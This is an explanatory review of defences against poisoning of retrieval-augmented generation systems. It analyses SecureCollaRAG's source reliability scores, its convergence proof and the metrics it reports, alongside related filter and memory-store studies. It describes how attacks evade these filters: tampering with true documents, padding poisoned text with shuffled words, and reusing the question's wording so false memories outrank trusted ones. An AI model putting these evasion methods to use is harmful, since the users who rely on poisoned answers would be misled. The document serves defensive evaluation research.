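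Each of the 50 trials had 50 queries, and each source supplied five documents per query. Malicious sources were always a minority, but the paper doesn't state the number of sources or the exact share that were malicious. A system that works with 10 per cent malicious sources may not work with 49 per cent.

The malicious sources also acted independently. Wang and colleagues model their defence on Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of systems that keep working when some participants behave arbitrarily. Researchers in that field usually assume that the faulty participants can coordinate, which is a harder problem than the one in this experiment.

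For the static attack, Wang and colleagues prepared material in advance. They wrote malicious content by hand for the medical and financial data, and attached wrong answers to the questions in the two general question sets. The second attack follows the PoisonedRAG method of Zou and colleagues. Its documents tend to resemble each other because they serve the same purpose, even when they come from sources that have no contact.

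Wang and colleagues designed the third attack, adaptive tampering, to avoid this resemblance. A language model generates methods for falsifying true documents in a particular field, and the attack picks among these methods at random. The altered documents keep most of their original text and structure. Because the attack prepares them before any query arrives, they may fit a particular question less well than PoisonedRAG's documents do.

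The poisoned documents in the training data also came from adaptive tampering, so the network was trained on many examples of the attack it later handled worst. The results don't show how well it would handle an equally subtle attack that was new to it.

### The reported scores

Wang and colleagues report average reliability scores for the medical and financial data only.

| Data and attack | Benign | Malicious | Gap |
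|---|---|---|---|
| MediNote, static | 0.983 | 0.009 | 0.974 |
| MediNote, PoisonedRAG | 0.885 | 0.018 | 0.867 |
| MediNote, adaptive tampering | 0.818 | 0.287 | 0.531 |
| Finance Alpaca, static | 0.998 | 0.012 | 0.986 |
| Finance Alpaca, PoisonedRAG | 0.852 | 0.016 | 0.836 |
| Finance Alpaca, adaptive tampering | 0.793 | 0.246 | 0.547 |

The pattern is similar in medicine and finance, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one dataset. Compared with the static attack, PoisonedRAG hardly raised the scores of malicious sources, but it lowered those of benign sources by 0.098 in medicine and 0.146 in finance. Benign sources lost credibility because of what other sources sent. Adaptive tampering narrowed the gap between benign and malicious scores further. It lowered the benign scores a little more, but about 80 per cent of the further narrowing came from higher scores for malicious sources,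 whose documents now looked more like those of benign sources.

These are averages, so a malicious score of 0.287 could mean that every malicious source scored about 0.287, or that most scored near zero and a few scored as high as honest ones. The difference matters if a server uses the scores to exclude sources. Wang and colleagues give no measure of spread between sources or between the 50 trials.

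The malicious sources' average score of 0.009 puts an upper limit on the retention, b, in the update rule. Each trial had 50 rounds, so a malicious source that started at 0.5 would still have a score of 0.5 × b^50 at the end, even if all its documents had a credibility of zero. The average is therefore possible only if b is at most about 0.92, or 0.91 if sources started at 1. With steady credibilities and a retention that low, the gap would reach 90 per cent of its final size within 29 rounds. This assumes that each trial started with fresh scores and that the published averages come from the last round. If the averages cover all the rounds, the retention must have been lower still.

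The scores also resolve an inconsistency in the paper. In the method description, documents that pass the filter trigger score updates, but the formula averages all the documents a source sent. If only the documents that passed had counted, every update would have pulled the score towards a value above the filter's threshold, and a malicious source could not have fallen from 0.5 to 0.009 unless the threshold was below 0.009. The experiments must therefore have counted rejected documents too.

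### Documents that got past the filter

For the medical data, Wang and colleagues also report how often the filter misjudged individual documents. They give true and false positive rates but don't say whether "positive" means benign or malicious. They treat a low true negative rate as a sign that an attack is hard to detect, which makes sense only if negatives are malicious documents. One of their formulas also assigns 1 to benign documents and 0 to malicious ones. On that reading, their false positive rate is the share of malicious documents the filter let through (the miss rate), and their false negative rate is the share of benign documents it rejected.

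The table shows these rates as percentages, with brackets for those measured without the language model's audit. The last column is the attack success rate, here the share of answers that a language model judged wrong. All figures except the gaps are for DeepSeek-V3.

| Attack on MediNote | Gap in source scores | Malicious documents accepted | Benign documents rejected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
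| Static | 0.974 | 5.67 (13.50) | 5.00 (11.60) | 0.60 |
| PoisonedRAG | 0.867 | 0.25 (6.67) | 6.86 (10.03) | 5.24 |
| Adaptive tampering | 0.531 | 6.38 (19.55) | 2.98 (11.01) | 5.72 |

Under adaptive tampering, the audit cut the share of malicious documents that got through from nearly one in five to about one in sixteen. Much of the filter's accuracy therefore came from a language model's training rather than from comparing sources. The audit would be less useful for facts outside that training, such as those in a hospital's private records.

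A wide gap in source scores didn't guarantee a low miss rate. In medicine, the static attack produced the widest gap, but the filter accepted far more of its documents than of PoisonedRAG's. In the ten-source example, the malicious sources send twenty documents a round, so a miss rate of 5.67 per cent would let through about one false document each time.

The miss rates are also hard to reconcile with the source scores. Under the static attack, documents from malicious sources should have had an average credibility of about 0.009, the score of their sources. If 5.67 per cent of them passed the threshold, those documents alone would have contributed at least 0.0567 times the threshold to that average, so the threshold can be no higher than 0.16. Under adaptive tampering, the average was 0.287 and only 6.38 per cent passed. Even if every document that passed had a credibility of 1, the rejected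 ones must have averaged at least 0.24, so the threshold must be above 0.24. No single threshold meets both conditions, and swapping the meanings of positive and negative leaves a similar conflict.

The figures can be consistent if the miss rate changed during the trials. Over 50 rounds, a miss rate of 5.67 per cent is equivalent to accepting every malicious document for just under three rounds and none afterwards. The filter may have made most of its mistakes early, while malicious sources still had scores close to their starting value, and those rounds would have had little influence on the final scores. In that case, the running scores may have helped a great deal. Alternatively, the scores and the miss rates may have come from different runs or settings. Scores and miss rates for each round would show which explanation is right, but Wang and colleagues report neither.

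The attack success rate reflects the source scores less directly, because it also depends on the model that writes the answer. Under PoisonedRAG on the medical data, the rate was 5.24 per cent with DeepSeek-V3, 10.52 with Llama 3 8B and 23.76 with Qwen. On the financial data, Qwen's rate was 22.20 per cent under PoisonedRAG and 9.08 under adaptive tampering, even though the gap in source scores was much wider under PoisonedRAG.

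The rate counts every answer judged wrong, whatever the cause. Some errors may have occurred because the filter removed the benign document with the answer, or because the model misread a true document. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the system was wrong when nobody attacked it, so their results can't separate these errors from successful attacks.

### How much did the running scores contribute?

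Wang and colleagues compared SecureCollaRAG with two defences that keep no running source scores. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. FilterRAG removes documents with an unusually high density of keywords. These are attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the four datasets and three models:

| Defence | Static | PoisonedRAG | Adaptive tampering |
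|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 69.7 | 58.5 |
| RobustRAG | 42.9 | 60.2 | 42.6 |
| FilterRAG | 10.4 | 17.7 | 30.5 |
| SecureCollaRAG | 8.7 | 15.5 | 19.3 |

SecureCollaRAG had a lower rate than FilterRAG in 32 of the 36 comparisons. Its average advantage was about two percentage points under the static attack and PoisonedRAG, where its source scores were furthest apart, and 11 points under adaptive tampering, where they were closest together. One would expect the opposite if the running scores were the main reason for its success. The training data may explain the pattern better, since the network had learned from examples of adaptive tampering, while FilterRAG looks for a sign that this attack doesn't leave.

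Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that removed only the audit, but none that removed only the reliability scores. They could have tested the scores' contribution by, for example, training and running the same network with every source's score fixed at 0.5. The wide gaps show that the network judged the two groups of sources very differently, but the running scores may simply have recorded those judgements.

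The paper also does not report AUROC, which would show how often a benign source outscored a malicious one, or the number of rounds needed to tell them apart. Such measures are practical for credibility scores. For example, *ReliableRAG* (2026) describes a related system in which a language model scores documents from 0 to 10, and reports how well those scores separate credible from less credible documents across all thresholds.

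### What the convergence proof establishes

Wang and colleagues support the system with three lemmas and a theorem. One lemma is the convergence result for smoothed scores, which assumes that the average credibility of a source's documents settles at some value. In SecureCollaRAG, the credibilities depend on the score, so the lemma assumes that the feedback loop settles, which is the hardest part of the problem. The lemma also allows the final value to depend on the starting score, as in the earlier example.

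This final value is only the credibility that the network assigns to the source over the long run, though Wang and colleagues call it the source's true, long-term credibility. If the network gives the cancer centre's unusual but accurate documents a credibility of 0.4, the centre's score converges to 0.4. The proof would work equally well for a network that rated long documents high and short ones low.

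*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) analyses a similar problem in a model where a receiver keeps a smoothed score of a sender's honesty. An honest report pulls the score towards 1, a detected lie pulls it towards 0, and an undetected lie leaves it where it is. The score therefore overstates the sender's honesty when the receiver misses some lies. If the sender is honest with probability q and the receiver detects a lie with probability p, the score averages, in the long run,

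q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × p)

A sender who is honest half the time and whose lies the receiver detects one time in five would average 0.83. In SecureCollaRAG, an undetected lie raises the source's score. If the network gave a credibility of 1 to every document it accepted and 0 to every lie it detected, the same sender would average 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. The score would converge, as the lemma requires, but to a value far above the sender's honesty rate of 0.5.

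### Do malicious documents form a separate cluster?

The other lemmas and the theorem depend on the network placing benign and malicious documents in separate groups. Wang and colleagues base this assumption on a plot made with t-SNE, a method that shows data with many dimensions as points on a flat page and tries to keep neighbours together. A clear boundary separates the malicious documents from the benign ones in their plot of the PoisonedRAG attack, but the two kinds are mixed in their plot of adaptive tampering. They present the mixed plot as proof that their attack is stealthy, but it also casts doubt on the assumption behind their guarantee.

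Neither plot can show how well the scores separated the sources. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a plot with perfectly distinct clusters can come from data whose clusters are barely separate. This is because t-SNE gives the same result if every squared distance in the data increases by the same amount. Suppose the squared distance between two documents is 1 within a group and 4 across groups, so documents in different groups are twice as far apart as documents in the same group. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives 101 and 104, so documents in different groups are now only about 1.5 per cent further apart, but the t-SNE plot would be the same.

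t-SNE can also hide real groups. Bergam and colleagues show that it can draw two obvious groups as a shapeless cloud when the data also contain one badly placed point. The mixed plot of adaptive tampering therefore doesn't prove that the documents are inseparable. The plot also shows the network's input features, whereas the lemma concerns the representations that the network computes from them. The document error rates are better evidence, and they suggest that, with the audit's help, the system could tell most but not all tampered documents from benign ones.

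The first lemma is meant to show that training produces the separation. Its proof relies on a part of the training objective that pulls documents of the same kind together and pushes the two kinds apart. But Wang and colleagues reduce its weight from 1 to 0 during training, so it has no influence by the end. Even at full weight, this part would only encourage separation and couldn't guarantee it on documents the network hasn't seen.

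Contrary to the next step in the proof, a straight boundary can't always divide the two groups, even if each is compact and no benign document lies close to a malicious one. For example, if benign documents occupy two opposite corners of a square with sides of length 1 and malicious documents occupy the other two, every benign document is 1 away from every malicious one, but no straight line separates the groups.

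### The bound on risk

The theorem concerns the system's risk in a round, which is the probability that a document is either malicious and accepted or benign and rejected. Its guarantee uses two constants. ε is the largest share of documents that the network fails to separate properly, and γ is the margin by which it separates the rest. The theorem states that the risk is at most

ε + (1 − ε) × e^(−γ)

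in every round, and that in the long run it is at most e^(−γ).

Wang and colleagues describe the risk as exponentially small, but the exponent is the margin, not the number of rounds, so the formula doesn't show the risk falling over time. They don't estimate ε or γ, but their second lemma uses the same expression as an upper limit on the average distance between a document's credibility and its correct label, which is 1 for benign and 0 for malicious. In the medical data under adaptive tampering, benign sources averaged 0.182 below 1 and malicious ones 0.287 above 0. If these scores reflect the average credibilities, the average distance is at least 0.18 whatever the mix of sources, so the theorem can't guarantee a risk below 18 per cent under this attack. The filter's measured error rates were much lower.

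The first bound follows from the separation assumption. The network separates a document properly with probability at least 1 − ε, and the filter judges properly separated documents correctly. The risk is therefore at most ε, which is already stricter than the published bound. To tighten the result, the proof then takes a limit that holds only for properly separated documents and applies it to those the network failed to separate. This step is invalid, but the published bound holds without it.

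The long-run bound does not follow, because malicious documents stay as common as before. The server keeps querying every source, and each one returns five documents per round regardless of its score. The proof relies on malicious documents becoming rarer as low-scoring sources lose weight, so that the network's failures eventually stop mattering. The convergence lemma doesn't fix this, since it shows only that scores settle, not that the network makes fewer mistakes.

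Suppose the network misjudges 5 per cent of documents in every round and separates the rest by a margin of 5. This satisfies all three lemmas, and every source's average credibility can settle as the third one requires. Under the theorem, the long-run risk should then be at most e^(−5), or 0.7 per cent, but it stays at 5 per cent. The risk is still at most ε, but that bound would also hold for a system that kept no source scores.

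## Which metrics show that the scores separate sources?

The average scores of benign and malicious sources can differ by the same amount whether a server ranks every benign source above every malicious one or ranks a malicious source first. Wang and colleagues report only group averages for SecureCollaRAG, and their values of 0.818 and 0.287 are consistent with both cases. Other metrics can distinguish between them.

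### Two trials with the same gap

The mean gap shows how far apart the two groups are on average:

mean gap = average benign score − average malicious score

Suppose the ten-source server runs two trials. In trial 1, all six benign sources score 0.818 and all four malicious ones score 0.287. In trial 2, B1 to B5 score 0.80 and B6 scores 0.908, while M1 to M3 score 0.05 and M4 scores 0.998. Each group's average is the same in both trials, so the gap between the two averages is 0.531 each time.

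In trial 1, any threshold between 0.287 and 0.818 sorts all ten sources correctly. In trial 2, the server gives M4 a higher score than any honest source, so a threshold high enough to exclude M4 would exclude every other source too.

The standardised difference measures the gap against the variation within each group:

standardised difference = mean gap ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standardised difference is the gap between the mean scores of benign and malicious sources, divided by the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of the two groups. In trial 2 the pooled standard deviation is 0.29 and the standardised difference is 1.8, which researchers would usually call large. In trial 1 the scores within each group don't vary, so the standardised difference has no finite value. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a difference of 1.8 would mean that a benign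 source outscored a malicious one 90 per cent of the time. The true figure in trial 2 is 75 per cent, because one malicious source's score is far from those of the other three.

Overlap measures how much of the two distributions coincides. It requires sorting the scores into bins:

overlap = sum over bins of the smaller of (share of benign sources, share of malicious sources)

An overlap of 0 means no bin contains both kinds of source, and 1 means the two distributions are identical. With bins 0.1 wide, B6 and M4 share the top bin in trial 2, and the overlap is 0.17. With bins 0.05 wide, they fall into separate bins and the overlap is 0, although M4 still has the highest score. Overlap is therefore unreliable with so few sources.

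AUROC compares every benign source with every malicious one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the benign source scores higher + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Pairing each of the 6 benign sources with each of the 4 malicious ones gives 24 pairs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the share of these pairs in which the benign source scores higher. In trial 1 the benign source scores higher in all 24, so AUROC is 1. In trial 2 it scores higher in the 18 pairs that involve M1, M2 or M3 and lower in the six that involve M4, so AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75. Random scores would give an average AUROC of 0.5. The curve plots the share of malicious sources caught against the share of benign ones wrongly rejected, at every possible threshold.

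AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an attack raised the scores of all the malicious sources in trial 1 from 0.287 to 0.75, AUROC would still be 1, but a server with its threshold at 0.5525 would trust all ten sources.

### Error rates at a threshold

Two error rates show what happens at a particular threshold:

false-positive rate = benign sources below the threshold ÷ all benign sources

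miss rate = malicious sources at or above the threshold ÷ all malicious sources

A system's operating point is the threshold it uses, together with the two resulting error rates, so it shows how the system actually performs. To compare two systems fairly, a study can also adjust both thresholds until each system wrongly rejects the same share of benign sources, such as 5 per cent, and then compare their miss rates. This miss rate at a fixed false-positive rate shows how well each system's ranking could perform with a well-chosen threshold.

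These rates are coarse because there are only ten sources. The false-positive rate moves in steps of about 17 points and the miss rate in steps of 25, so keeping the false-positive rate within 5 per cent means rejecting no benign source. At a threshold of 0.5525, trial 2 has a false-positive rate of 0 and a miss rate of 25 per cent, but either could change considerably if one source crossed the threshold.

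A perfect result on a handful of sources also proves little. If the server rejects none of six benign sources, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it misses none of four malicious ones, the true miss rate could be as high as 53 per cent. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 5 per cent would require testing 59 benign sources without an error.

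AUROC gives somewhat more information because it uses the whole ranking. If the scores were random, all six benign sources would outrank all four malicious ones in only one of 210 trials on average, so an AUROC of 1 is good evidence that the scores distinguish benign sources from malicious ones. However, random scores would reach 0.75 or more in 13 per cent of trials.

### Documents are not extra sources

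Counting documents gives a larger sample, but the usual margin of error assumes that the documents are independent. In a 50-round trial, the six benign sources send a total of 1,500 documents. If the filter rejects 45 of them, or 3 per cent, the margin of error under that assumption is about 0.9 percentage points either way.

But all 45 lost documents could come from B6, the cancer centre, which would then have lost 18 per cent of its documents while the other five sources lost none. The 1,500 documents are weak evidence of whether a seventh hospital would be treated like B6 or like the rest. If verdicts on the same source have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,500 documents provide only as much information as about 58 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 4.4 points.

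Sources in the same trial aren't fully independent. In SecureCollaRAG, the scores of benign sources fell when the malicious sources changed their attack. The whole trial is a safer unit of analysis, provided each trial draws new sources.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026) use a cluster bootstrap for a similar problem in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, a preprint on filters that screen retrieved documents. They draw 40 questions at random from their 40 test questions, allowing repeats, and keep all the results for each question together. They do this 1,000 times, using the same questions for both systems in a comparison, to see how much the difference between the systems varies. A study of source scores could resample whole trials in the same way. Kumar and Sahaym also warn against using the variation between repeated runs as a margin of error, because their five runs retrieved almost the same documents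 and so were bound to agree.

### Calibration, graded reliability and speed

Calibration error tests whether a score can be read as a probability. If sources with scores near 0.8 are honest 80 per cent of the time, and the same holds at other levels, the scores are well calibrated. For each bin, one compares the average score with the share of sources that are benign:

calibration error = sum over bins of (sources in bin ÷ all sources) × |average score − share benign|

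With the fifteen equal bins that Kumar and Sahaym use, calibration error is 0.224 in both trials. No bin contains both kinds of source, so the formula gives the average distance of benign scores from 1 and malicious scores from 0, which depends only on the group averages. Calibration error therefore misses M4, as the mean gap does. It also penalises trial 1, despite its perfect ranking, because the server gives benign sources 0.818 instead of 1.

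| Metric | Trial 1 | Trial 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Standardised difference | no finite value | 1.8 |
| Overlap, bins 0.1 wide | 0 | 17% |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.75 |
| Miss rate with no benign source rejected | 0 | 25% |
| Calibration error | 0.224 | 0.224 |

Some scores aren't meant as the probability that a source is honest. RA-RAG's score, for example, estimates the share of a source's answers that are correct. Such scores need a comparison with each source's true share, and correlation is a common choice. Pearson correlation shows how closely the scores follow a straight line when plotted against true reliability:

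Pearson correlation = covariance of score and true reliability ÷ product of their standard deviations

Spearman correlation applies Pearson's formula to ranks, so it shows only whether the order is right. Suppose six sources are 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 per cent accurate, and an additive rule gives them 40, 10.2, 10.1, 10, 9.9 and 9.8 points. This is roughly the pattern in dRAG, where one clean source's score rose above the rest, which stayed near their starting value. Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is perfect, but Pearson correlation is only 0.66 because the last five scores are nearly equal.

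Neither correlation shows whether the scores are accurate. If a server gave every source half its true reliability, both correlations would still be 1. A figure like the 0.99 that RA-RAG reached for an account on X therefore needs to be reported with the average error.

Speed is the number of rounds until the server classifies a source correctly. The strictest count ends at the first round after which the score stays on the right side of the threshold for the rest of the trial. Stopping at the first crossing would make a noisy score look faster than it is. The result also has to include sources that the server never classifies correctly. If the server classifies M1 to M3 correctly after ten rounds but never does so for M4, an average over the first three is ten rounds and leaves out M4. A study can avoid this by reporting the share of sources still misclassified after 10, 20 and 50 rounds.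 For specialists, it should also report the number of rounds in which each source supplied documents.

### Attack success and accuracy

None of these metrics shows whether users got the right answers. For a targeted attack, the attack success rate is

attacked queries that get the attacker's answer ÷ all attacked queries

Accuracy is the share of queries that get the correct answer, and attack success rate is the share that get the wrong answer the attacker intended. The two don't add up to 100 per cent, because a system can also give a different wrong answer or decline to answer.

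Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report both accuracy and attack success rate for thirteen attacks. In one test, they ran the PoisonedRAG attack on MS MARCO after adding texts that contained the correct answers. The system gave the attacker's answer to 30 per cent of queries and the correct one to 34 per cent, so more than a third got neither. Wang and colleagues count every answer judged wrong as a successful attack, so by their definition the success rate would have been 66 per cent.

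The data can also lower attack success without any help from a defence. These are the results, in per cent, that Zhang and colleagues report for the same attack on an undefended system using Natural Questions:

| Stored texts | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 62 | 27 |
| With extra correct texts | 11 | 65 |
| With many extra correct texts | 3 | 89 |

A study that tested its source scores only on the last collection could report an attack success rate of 3 per cent even if the scores had no effect. To show that the scores lowered the rate, it also needs to run the same queries with the scores switched off.

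Accuracy on clean queries, when nobody is attacking, shows how much the defence reduces normal performance. A server that rejects every source has an attack success rate of zero, but it can't answer anything from its documents.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence used. Their table of evaluations suggests that this count slightly overstates the gap in reporting. The 12 include RobustRAG, which doesn't classify documents and so has no such rate, and another defence whose paper gives only a target rate. Only one of the 21 reports a ranking metric such as AUROC. SecureCollaRAG is among those that report false positives, but for documents rather than sources.

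They then tested ten defences on the same retrieved documents, using general, medical, financial and legal collections. One was a neural network of their own that estimates the probability that a document is poisoned. On ordinary poisoned medical texts, it made no mistakes. These texts were much shorter than the genuine ones, so Kumar and Sahaym padded them to normal length with randomly shuffled words from clean documents:

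| Poisoned medical texts | AUROC | Missed at 5% false positives | Missed at the network's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpadded | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Padded with shuffled words | 0.953 | 32.1% | 98.6% |

The network let through nearly every poisoned text despite an AUROC of 0.953. It had learned to give short documents higher suspicion scores, so padding the poisoned texts brought their scores below the blocking threshold. AUROC stayed high because most of them still scored slightly higher than genuine texts. In a related test, removing document length from the network's inputs cut its miss rate from 98.8 to 2.6 per cent.

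Kumar and Sahaym call this calibration collapse, and a different threshold can partly repair it. In a version of the test that used ordinary prose as padding, they reset the threshold using clean documents from other queries. The miss rate fell from 98.3 to 75.0 per cent, while the share of clean documents blocked rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Signal collapse is their term for cases where the ranking itself fails. When they removed both the difference in length and the target question from the medical poison, AUROC fell to 0.503, so no threshold could have helped.

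A low miss rate can be just as misleading if the threshold is too strict. On the financial data, their version of one stage of TrustRAG, another published filter, missed under 1 per cent of poisoned documents but blocked 66.5 per cent of clean ones.

The experiment used only 40 test questions per collection and one retriever. The collapse also depended on the type of model, since a decision-tree model with the same inputs still caught all the padded texts. The experiment shows that AUROC can stay high while a filter fails, but not how often this happens in published systems.

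### Clues left by the benchmark

The other clue in the medical poison was the target question. The released code for PoisonedRAG puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every poisoned text. A filter can therefore easily recognise poison without checking whether the text is true. On the original PoisonedRAG texts for Natural Questions, a test that mainly checked whether a document contained the question caught every poisoned document and wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of clean ones.

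Eight of the 21 evaluations definitely used poison with this clue, according to Kumar and Sahaym. Five used texts with a different clue, such as unusual length or repeated passages. Two used other kinds of poison. The published material on the remaining six, including SecureCollaRAG, was not enough to tell.

A filter can perform much worse when the poisoned texts no longer contain the question. Kumar and Sahaym deleted it from the original PoisonedRAG texts and changed nothing else. The retriever still found 93 per cent of the texts. The AUROC of RAGuard, a published filter that they rebuilt from its description, fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate rose from 19.1 to 76.3 per cent.

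Source scores have the same problem because their evidence comes from the document checker. If the checker flags every document that repeats the question, M1's score will fall quickly, and the gap between M1 and the honest sources will look large. That gap would shrink or disappear as soon as M1's operator stopped repeating the question. Only a test on documents that don't repeat the question would reveal this.

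### When the source's name gives away the answer

Kumar and Sahaym also keep a trust score for each source. It is a beta score, but it counts in the opposite direction from Jøsang and Ismail's, so a higher number means a worse record:

score = a ÷ (a + b)

Here a counts documents from the source that a reviewer confirmed as poisoned, and b counts those confirmed as clean. The score changes how strict the filter is with the source's next document. The filter blocks the document if its estimated probability of being poisoned is at least

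1 ÷ (1 + ρ × κ)

ρ is how many times worse it is to let a poisoned document through than to block a clean one. κ compares the source's odds of sending poison with a newcomer's. It starts at 1 and stays between 0.25 and 20.

Suppose ρ is 5 and a newcomer's score is 0.343, the value they used. The newcomer's threshold is then 1/6, or 0.167. A source whose score has risen to 0.6 has a κ of 2.9 and a threshold of about 0.065. If a document has a 10 per cent chance of being poisoned, the filter would therefore accept it from the newcomer but block it from the other source.

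In the padded medical test, adding source trust raised AUROC from 0.953 to 0.998, but this is not evidence that the trust score works. Kumar and Sahaym had to invent the sources, and in their data a source's identity alone showed whether a document was poisoned, giving an AUROC of 1.000. They call this provenance leakage and say that none of their trust figures should count as a detection result. Even with this leakage, the filter missed 98.2 per cent of the poisoned texts at its own threshold.

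A benchmark like this can't test a source score because, as in the TrustPropRAG experiment, one correct verdict on a source is enough to classify everything it sends. A running average, a beta score, exponential smoothing and a fixed list of the first verdict on each source would all separate the sources, so the benchmark couldn't show which rule was best.

Suppose instead that 5 per cent of the documents from benign sources and 20 per cent of those from malicious sources are false. If all ten sources send the same number of documents, ranking the documents by source alone gives an AUROC of 0.68. Knowing the source still helps, but the server also has to gather evidence over many rounds and check individual documents.

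SecureCollaRAG's test of source scores may have the same weakness. The malicious sources had average scores under 0.02 in two of the three attacks, which suggests that the network rated nearly all their documents as bad. Wang and colleagues don't report how many true documents the malicious sources sent.

### Source trust when the verdicts are wrong

Kumar and Sahaym studied wrong verdicts in a separate analysis of the trust score, using formulas and simulations instead of real documents. Before adding each new verdict, their rule multiplies the poisoned count by 0.995 and the clean count by 0.98. Bad evidence therefore fades more slowly than good evidence, which makes it harder for an attacker to repair its record. If a share p of the verdicts on a source say "poisoned", its score settles at

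4p ÷ (1 + 3p)

This also makes the score harsh on honest sources. Suppose B1 sends only clean documents but reviewers wrongly mark 12 per cent of them as poisoned. B1's score settles at 0.35, slightly worse than a newcomer's 0.343. If both counts faded at the same rate, B1 would score worse than a newcomer only if more than 34 per cent of the verdicts were wrong. The ranking would still be right, because a source that sent only poison would score 0.97 with the same 12 per cent error rate, but the filter would treat an honest source with a long record more strictly than an unknown one.

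The starting score matters too. A source with a long clean record could send 19 documents confirmed as poisoned before its score was as bad as a new source's. If new sources started at 0.05 instead of 0.343, it could send only three.

The reviewers must also work independently of the filter. In an earlier version of the system, the filter's decisions updated the trust scores, and a peer reviewer warned that this would reinforce the filter's mistakes. When Kumar and Sahaym simulated this, every honest source eventually lost its good standing. SecureCollaRAG also uses its filter's output to score sources, so it could face a similar risk. However, the simulation used invented error patterns and doesn't show how SecureCollaRAG would behave.

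Kumar and Sahaym say that no defence they surveyed keeps per-source trust with a defined feedback channel. This isn't true of the whole field, since dRAG, which they don't cite, updates each source's reliability score according to whether the answer was correct. SecureCollaRAG, which they did survey, also keeps a running score for each source, so their claim holds only if feedback must come from outside the filter. Of the three works they cite for the claim, RA-RAG computes its scores in one batch, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon weight types of source rather than individual ones.

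### Perfect separation can leave the answer unprotected

Even if the scores separate sources perfectly, they may have too little influence on which documents the system uses. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, found this problem in Aegis, an open-source memory store for AI agents. Aegis gives each memory a fixed trust value based on how it arrived. Content from the user's own conversations gets 0.7, while content from web pages, tools or other agents gets 0. These values don't accumulate over rounds, but Aegis uses them much as it could use source scores.

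Karunanidhi added three false memories for each of 120 questions about long chat histories, which made up 1.2 per cent of the collection. All the false memories had a trust value of 0 and all the genuine ones had 0.7, so trust separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

| Condition | Accuracy | False memories in the retrieved context |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0% | 0% |
| Attack, trust ignored | 30.0% | 20.0% |
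| Attack, default trust weight | 31.7% | 20.0% |
| Attack, higher trust weight | 47.5% | 8.8% |

The default setting made no detectable difference to accuracy, because similarity outweighed trust. Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum, in which similarity to the question has a weight of 0.60 and trust a weight of 0.15. With everything else equal, a trusted memory stays ahead only if the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is less than

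(trust weight × difference in trust) ÷ similarity weight = 0.15 × 0.7 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175

The sentence that introduces this condition in the paper states it backwards, but a figure caption gives it correctly. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, which made them 0.32 more similar to the questions than the genuine evidence was. If a genuine memory has a similarity of 0.50, it scores 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.405. The false one then has a similarity of 0.82 and gets a higher score of 0.60 × 0.82 = 0.492.

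If SecureCollaRAG's averages replaced the trust values, the difference in trust would be 0.531, but the margin would be only 0.133. A wide gap between scores could therefore have little effect on which documents the model reads.

The higher setting weighted trust at 0.35 and similarity at 0.45. The margin rose to 0.544, enough to beat the false memories, but the new weights nearly excluded untrusted content. A trusted memory with a similarity of only 0.50 scores 0.47, while an untrusted one can't score more than 0.45 even if it matches the question perfectly.

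Karunanidhi tested the effect of a wrongly low score by giving the genuine evidence a trust value of 0, with no attack. Accuracy was 85.8 per cent with trust switched off and 4.2 per cent with the higher weight, where no memory containing an answer reached the model for any of the 120 questions. This was a deliberate worst case, but an honest specialist's evidence would be kept from the model in the same way if the specialist's score were too low.

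In another test, Karunanidhi gave a trust value of 0 to genuine material making up about a fifth of the collection, and then added the false memories. The higher weight raised accuracy from 31.7 to 70.0 per cent. But none of that genuine material contained answers, so hiding it also removed distractions and made the result look better than it would in ordinary use.

Multiplying similarity by reliability, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon do, would change the margin but not remove the trade-off. If the benign source scores 0.818 and the malicious one 0.287, a malicious document would need to be 2.85 times as similar to the query as a benign one to outrank it. A true document from an honest source that scores 0.287 would need the same advantage. Karunanidhi proposes limiting the share of the retrieved context that untrusted content can occupy, so that it neither dominates the context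 nor disappears from it, but has not built or tested this.

Karunanidhi argues that studies should report utility retained, which is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without one. In the main test, utility retained was 35 per cent with no defence and 56 per cent with the higher trust weight. Attack success would not have shown the damage in the worst-case test, where 96 per cent of the replies declined to answer even though there was no attack.

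A content filter that checks for hidden instructions and leaked passwords, among other things, also screened the 360 false memories in the main test and rejected none of them. If a source's score relied only on verdicts like these, the attacker's score would never fall.

### Figures that a study should report

The most useful thing to publish is every source's score after every round, along with whether the source was malicious. For ten sources, 50 rounds and 50 trials, that is only 25,000 numbers, and other researchers could calculate any of the separation metrics from them. A paper should also give these figures:

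- the number of benign and malicious sources in each trial, the starting score, the update rule and its settings
- the share of false documents from each source, and the AUROC that source identity alone would achieve on documents
- the mean gap with the spread of scores in each group, and AUROC for sources
- the threshold, how the researchers chose it, and the number of sources wrongly rejected and missed at that threshold
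- the miss rate at a fixed false-positive rate, if there are enough benign sources to measure it
- the share of sources still misclassified after set numbers of rounds, and how many false documents the system accepted in the meantime
- calibration error if the score is meant as a probability, or correlation and average error if it estimates graded reliability
- accuracy with and without an attack, and the attack success rate with its definition, each measured with the source scores switched on and off

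The margins of error should come from resampling whole trials, and the threshold should come from different trials than the ones used to test it. At least one test should remove obvious clues such as the repeated question. Another should give some honest sources low scores to measure how much correct information the system loses when it misjudges them.

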